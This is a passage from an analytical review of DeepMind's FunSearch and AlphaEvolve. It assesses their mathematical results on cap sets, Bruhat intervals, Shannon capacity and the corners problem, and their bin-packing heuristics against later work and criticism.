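In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch built on the same basic idea. This was the first serious test of Davis's forecast, and Davis reviewed the evidence within weeks in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). DeepMind had tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on the best known answer to 13 of them. AlphaEvolve had also found savings in Google's own computing, including a 1 per cent cut in the training time of its Gemini models.

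Davis had wondered whether FunSearch would ever be useful beyond its first four problems. He now wrote that the number and breadth of AlphaEvolve's successes gave "a clear positive answer". He was especially struck that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions. He still doubted that the mathematical results mattered much, and he complained again about unreported failures, because DeepMind had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records. The description "least promising" looks wrong, though "niche" is still fair for a method that needs a program to score every candidate.

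*Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, January 2026) directly compares the two systems. The team studied permutations, which are reorderings of $n$ objects. They looked for pairs of permutations with the largest possible d-invariant, a whole number that a computer can quickly calculate for any pair. They already knew how to reach $2n-4$ when $n$ is even and $2n-5$ when it is odd, and they wanted to know whether a larger value was possible.

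They tried FunSearch first, mostly with a small, cheap model from Mistral. It cost about $10 in total and found programs whose results came close to the known values. After a small change by hand, one of these programs reached $2n-5$ for every $n$, which matches the known construction for odd $n$ and is one less for even $n$.

AlphaEvolve ran overnight with two Gemini models and tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs for about $70 at public prices. When $n$ is a power of 2, its best program reached $\frac{n}{2}\log_2 n$. For 1,024 objects that is 5,120, compared with 2,044 from the old construction. Within days the mathematicians understood why the program worked and had proved that the pattern continues for every power of 2.

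The two systems used their models very differently. The FunSearch prompt contained a one-sentence goal and instructions to make small changes and keep the code short. The AlphaEvolve prompt included an explanation of the problem, the best known values and advice to look for a general construction instead of relying on search. It ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" Ellenberg and colleagues also cite earlier AlphaEvolve experiments in which expert advice in the prompt almost always helped, as did a more expensive model. With FunSearch, they had found no consistent benefit from paying for a better model.

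This supports a milder version of Davis's complaint. A model's mathematical ability makes little difference if the prompt says almost nothing about the problem, and the model can deserve more of the credit once the prompt includes the problem. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the model, the prompt and the scoring all differed. The team scored AlphaEvolve's programs on every $n$ from 10 to 50, while its FunSearch runs often used a single value. Scoring FunSearch on many values at once had given weak results in earlier work.

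The successful permutations were already known, but their use in this problem was new. One of them reverses the binary digits of each number, so that with three digits 001 becomes 100 and 1 moves to 4. Computer scientists call this bit reversal, and the name appeared in AlphaEvolve's logs, so the model may have recalled the permutations from its training data. The mathematicians already had the pair for $n=8$ but had not noticed the pattern.

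The scoring did not pick out the idea at first either. Programs that computed these permutations appeared earlier in the run, but the search did not select them because they did badly when $n$ was not a power of 2. A later program computed the same permutations and also did tolerably well for other values of $n$. It was long and full of useless code, and the mathematicians had to work out which small part mattered.

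The paper has five authors, all human. In the acknowledgements, they thank AlphaEvolve, perhaps jokingly, for "stimulating discussions". They also credit Adam Zsolt Wagner with essential contributions and explain that he "cannot be named as a coauthor for technical reasons".

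## How new and how important were the results?

FunSearch's lower bound on the growth constant is only 0.0022 above Tyrrell's, but the cap sets it guarantees become larger than his by a further factor of about two with every 700 dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues correctly call this "the largest improvement in 20 years", but the only other improvement in that time was Tyrrell's, of 0.0006. Edel's improvement in 2004 was more than three times as large as FunSearch's.

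In dimension 8 the gain was 16 vectors, or about 3 per cent. Omar Fawzi's slides list the growth constant as the "main question" and single dimensions as "also of interest". The 512 vectors did not directly help with the main question, because the bound they imply on the constant is weaker even than the Hill cap's. Alhussein Fawzi told *Nature* that the team had not proved that 512 was the maximum, only gone "beyond what was known before" (Castelvecchi, 2023). Holden later derived the set from the Hill cap, which makes it look less novel.

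### Tao's favourite question

Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduce the cap set problem by quoting the Fields Medallist Terence Tao, who once called it "perhaps my favourite open question". Google DeepMind's announcement (2023) repeated the remark without the word "perhaps".

Tao made the remark on his blog in February 2007. A week later, 11011110's *Two new blogs, two unsolved problems* (2007) reported that he was asking how the largest size of a cap set grows with the dimension $n$. The best upper bound then known was a constant times $3^n/n$, which Roy Meshulam had proved in 1995. It mainly left open whether the growth constant was below 3, which Ellenberg and Gijswijt settled seven years before FunSearch.

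Davis makes this point in a footnote, though he misstates the question. He writes that Tao chiefly hoped to learn whether cap sets can fill a constant share of the space in every dimension. Mathematicians had ruled that out in 1982, and Meshulam's bound rules it out too, because $1/n$ shrinks to zero. Davis is still right that the main part of Tao's question was no longer open. The exact value of the growth constant was still unknown, and FunSearch's result bears on it, but Tao's enthusiasm in 2007 is weak evidence that a small rise in the lower bound in 2023 was important.

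Tao praised FunSearch as a method, telling *MIT Technology Review* in December 2023 that it was a promising approach and an interesting way to use LLMs. Ellenberg similarly told Castelvecchi that he was most excited by "modelling new modes of human–machine collaboration".

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also argue that the problem matters because progress on it leads to progress in other parts of combinatorics. They give the example of the upper bound, whose proof quickly led to results on other problems, but they name no such consequence of a better lower bound.

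### The records since 2023

*The cap set constant*, an online table of bounds in a collection that Tao hosts, ends with FunSearch's 2.2202. Three higher bounds have followed.

| Year | Source of the bound | Lower bound | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | Hill cap | 2.1955 | |
| 1994 | Calderbank and Fishburn | 2.2101 | 0.0146 |
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 | 0.0073 |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 | 0.0006 |
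| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 | 0.0022 |
| 2025 | *X-evolve* | 2.2203 | 0.0001 |
| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 | 0.0014 |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 | 0.0075 |

The system in *X-evolve* also uses language models, mainly two free ones, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 4 Maverick. The model writes a program and gives several options for some of its parts. An ordinary search then tries combinations of the options without calling the model again. One such program had about $10^{15}$ versions and produced an admissible set of length 27; FunSearch's longest had length 24. The team reports needing up to a hundred times fewer model calls than earlier methods.

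In dimension 8 the system matched FunSearch's 512 vectors but did not beat them, and the record still stands. Its prompt included a hint that scores depended on relationships between certain entries, including an entry and its mirror image, the pattern the FunSearch team had found in its own record-breaking program. The *X-evolve* team found that such hints greatly improved the final results.

Eric Naslund announced his bound on 8 September 2026, and Lu, an independent researcher, improved on it two months later. Lu's bound is 0.0090 above FunSearch's, an increase about four times as large as the one FunSearch made. The paper reports no use of AI in finding the construction, but one component of that construction came from FunSearch.

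In the older method, a person replaces each digit of an admissible vector with members of small cap sets. Lu instead uses small sets that contain lines, which allows the sets to be larger, and blocks lines in the final set by other means. A toy version uses the six vectors of length 3 with a single nonzero entry (100, 200, 010, 020, 001 and 002). Call the zeros "marked" and the other entries "ordinary". Two marked entries and one ordinary entry cannot sum to zero. Any three of the six vectors include two with nonzero entries in different positions, so at some position the three have exactly two marked entries and one ordinary entry. The six vectors therefore form a cap set.

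Lu replaces most of the single digits with blocks of seven digits. There are 182 marked blocks and 200 ordinary ones, and again two marked blocks and one ordinary block never sum to zero. The patterns come from a family of 352 sets, published in 1997, in which any three sets that are not all the same have an element that belongs to exactly two of them. Lu chains fourteen of these patterns together and nests the result inside itself, adding 1,000 dimensions each time. With some further restrictions on the chains, three vectors can sum to zero only if they have the same pattern.

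That leaves lines among vectors with the same pattern. Lu removes them by allowing only certain combinations of blocks, chosen using large cap sets already known to exist. A better lower bound on the growth constant guarantees larger cap sets for this step, which then give a better lower bound. Starting from a bound of 2, the first pass gives 2.22887, and nine more raise it to 2.22921.

The blocks draw on FunSearch's set of 512 vectors. Deleting the first digit of each vector leaves 160 seven-digit vectors that appear twice. Those 160 make up most of the marked blocks, and the ordinary blocks are all the vectors that neither coincide with one of them nor complete a line with two of them. The set did not help raise the growth constant in 2023, but it later contributed to the largest rise since 1994. This later use is the best evidence so far that the dimension 8 result mattered to mathematicians,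 although Holden's derivation shows that they could have reached an equivalent set without FunSearch.

Lu also cites a 2026 theorem by Hametner and Tyrrell that for any cap set of $s$ vectors in dimension $n$, there is a cap set of $t$ vectors in some higher dimension $m$ with a better growth rate, meaning $t^{1/m} > s^{1/n}$. No single cap set can therefore give the exact growth constant. The theorem does not by itself provide a competitive new bound, because that requires knowing how many vectors and dimensions each step to a better cap set adds.

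The upper bound has not improved since 2016. Lu's figure of 2.7551 is a more precise value from Ellenberg and Gijswijt's proof. The lower-bound improvements since Tyrrell's, including FunSearch's, have together closed about 2 per cent of the gap between the two bounds.

### Two lesser-known results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report results on two other mathematical problems in the paper's supplement. One concerns the Shannon capacity, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. The symbols sent over the channel are arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse neighbours. The aim is to find as many words as possible that no receiver could mix up. With 11 symbols, FunSearch found 754 such words of length four, six more than the previous record. Like the cap set record in dimension 8, this one covers a single case, and Davis notes that it apparently did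 not improve the estimate of the capacity.

The other is the corners problem, which asks for large sets of pairs of length-$n$ vectors that contain no triple of the form $(x,y)$, $(x+\lambda,y)$, $(x,y+\lambda)$ with $\lambda$ not zero. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 3.391 to 3.421 for vectors with entries 0 and 1, and from 7 to 7.280 for entries 0, 1 and 2. These increases cover about 5 and 14 per cent of the distance to the trivial upper limits of 4 and 9, far more than the 0.4 per cent on cap sets. The previous bounds came from a 2021 paper that Omar Fawzi co-wrote. The corners problem is less famous, which probably explains why these results received so little attention.

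### Online bin packing

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. In the online version, the packer must place each item before seeing the next. Two simple, standard rules are **first fit**, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and **best fit**, which puts it in the bin where it leaves the least space.

FunSearch evolved a function that takes an item's size and the free space in each bin, and returns a score for every bin. The skeleton then puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The search began with the best-fit heuristic.

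The weakness of best fit shows up in one test collection, where bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 41 arrives when one bin has 60 units free and another has 100. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 19, which is too small for any item. FunSearch's best rule for this collection puts it in the second, leaving 59 units that a later item can use.

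That rule divides gap sizes into eleven bands, but its behavior is simple. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, the rule puts it there, preferring the tightest band. Otherwise it takes the earliest bin that would still have at least 22 units free, opening a new one if necessary. The code also ranks gaps of 8 to 21, but the rule never leaves one because an unopened bin always scores higher.

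Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance.

| Test collection | Items per instance | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
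| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

An OR1 instance needs about 50 bins, and FunSearch's rule uses about one fewer than best fit for every four instances. In OR4, where an instance needs roughly 400 bins, it uses about ten fewer per instance. The last three collections draw item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that the team chose because it resembles those found in many real scheduling problems. The largest instance needs about 40,000 bins. Best fit uses some 1,500 more than the lower bound, and FunSearch's rule about a dozen more. The advantage probably grows with the number of items because holding space open for a well-fitting item helps only if enough items are still to come.

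The result in the last row comes from a single instance, but the general finding does not depend on it. In ten separate runs, the evolved rules averaged 0.44 per cent on the 10,000-item collection, and all of them beat best fit.

### A rule fitted to its test

FunSearch had an advantage over best fit because Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved its rules on generated instances with the same distribution of item sizes as the tests. They then used separate instances from that distribution to choose the winner. This is sound practice for showing that a rule works on new items of the same kind, including in longer sequences, but it doesn't show how well the rule works on other kinds of items. First fit and best fit, by contrast, make no assumptions about which items will arrive.

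The published code makes it easy to find a case where the rule fails badly. Suppose every item has size 70. Two fit in a bin of 150 with 10 units to spare, and best fit packs them that way. FunSearch's rule never leaves a gap of 10, so it gives every item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as necessary. Its thresholds also depend on the units. Doubling the size of every item and bin doesn't change how best fit packs them, but the evolved rule can then leave gaps of 22 to 39, all too small for any item.

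The winning rule for the Weibull collections has only three lines of arithmetic, but it is harder to understand. Its last step subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so the choice depends on the order in which the bins are listed, for no obvious reason. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain the general strategy of avoiding small gaps, but not this step.

Evolving rules for bin packing was not new either. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite work by Edmund Burke and others, who evolved rules that matched first fit in 2006 and best fit in 2007. By 2010 they had rules that beat best fit by using the sizes of earlier items. Some of the evolved rules also worked on larger instances than those used to evolve them, as FunSearch's did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the difference is that the earlier researchers had to define by hand the components from which a rule could be built,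 while FunSearch's language model made this unnecessary.

The FunSearch team did not test FunSearch against any of those rules. They also cite online algorithms with strong worst-case guarantees but did not test against them, saying that these often perform poorly in practice. Davis could not determine whether first fit and best fit were the state of the art. The *X-evolve* team later used the same two rules for comparison, so its success doesn't show whether they were.

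Sim, Renau and Hart ran a broader test in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), comparing LLM-generated bin packing rules with established ones on a large and varied collection of instances. Most of the LLM-generated rules did not generalise well, while simple existing rules did. They concluded that the gains from such specialised rules should be weighed against the considerable cost of producing them.

None of this contradicts the *Nature* paper's main claim about bin packing, that FunSearch found rules that "improve on widely used baselines". The paper says the comparison used simulated data. Kohli told the press that nothing in existence was more effective, which goes well beyond what a test against two simple rules can show. A company that packs the same mix of items every day might still prefer a rule fitted to that mix, but the team did not test such a rule on real shipments or computing jobs.
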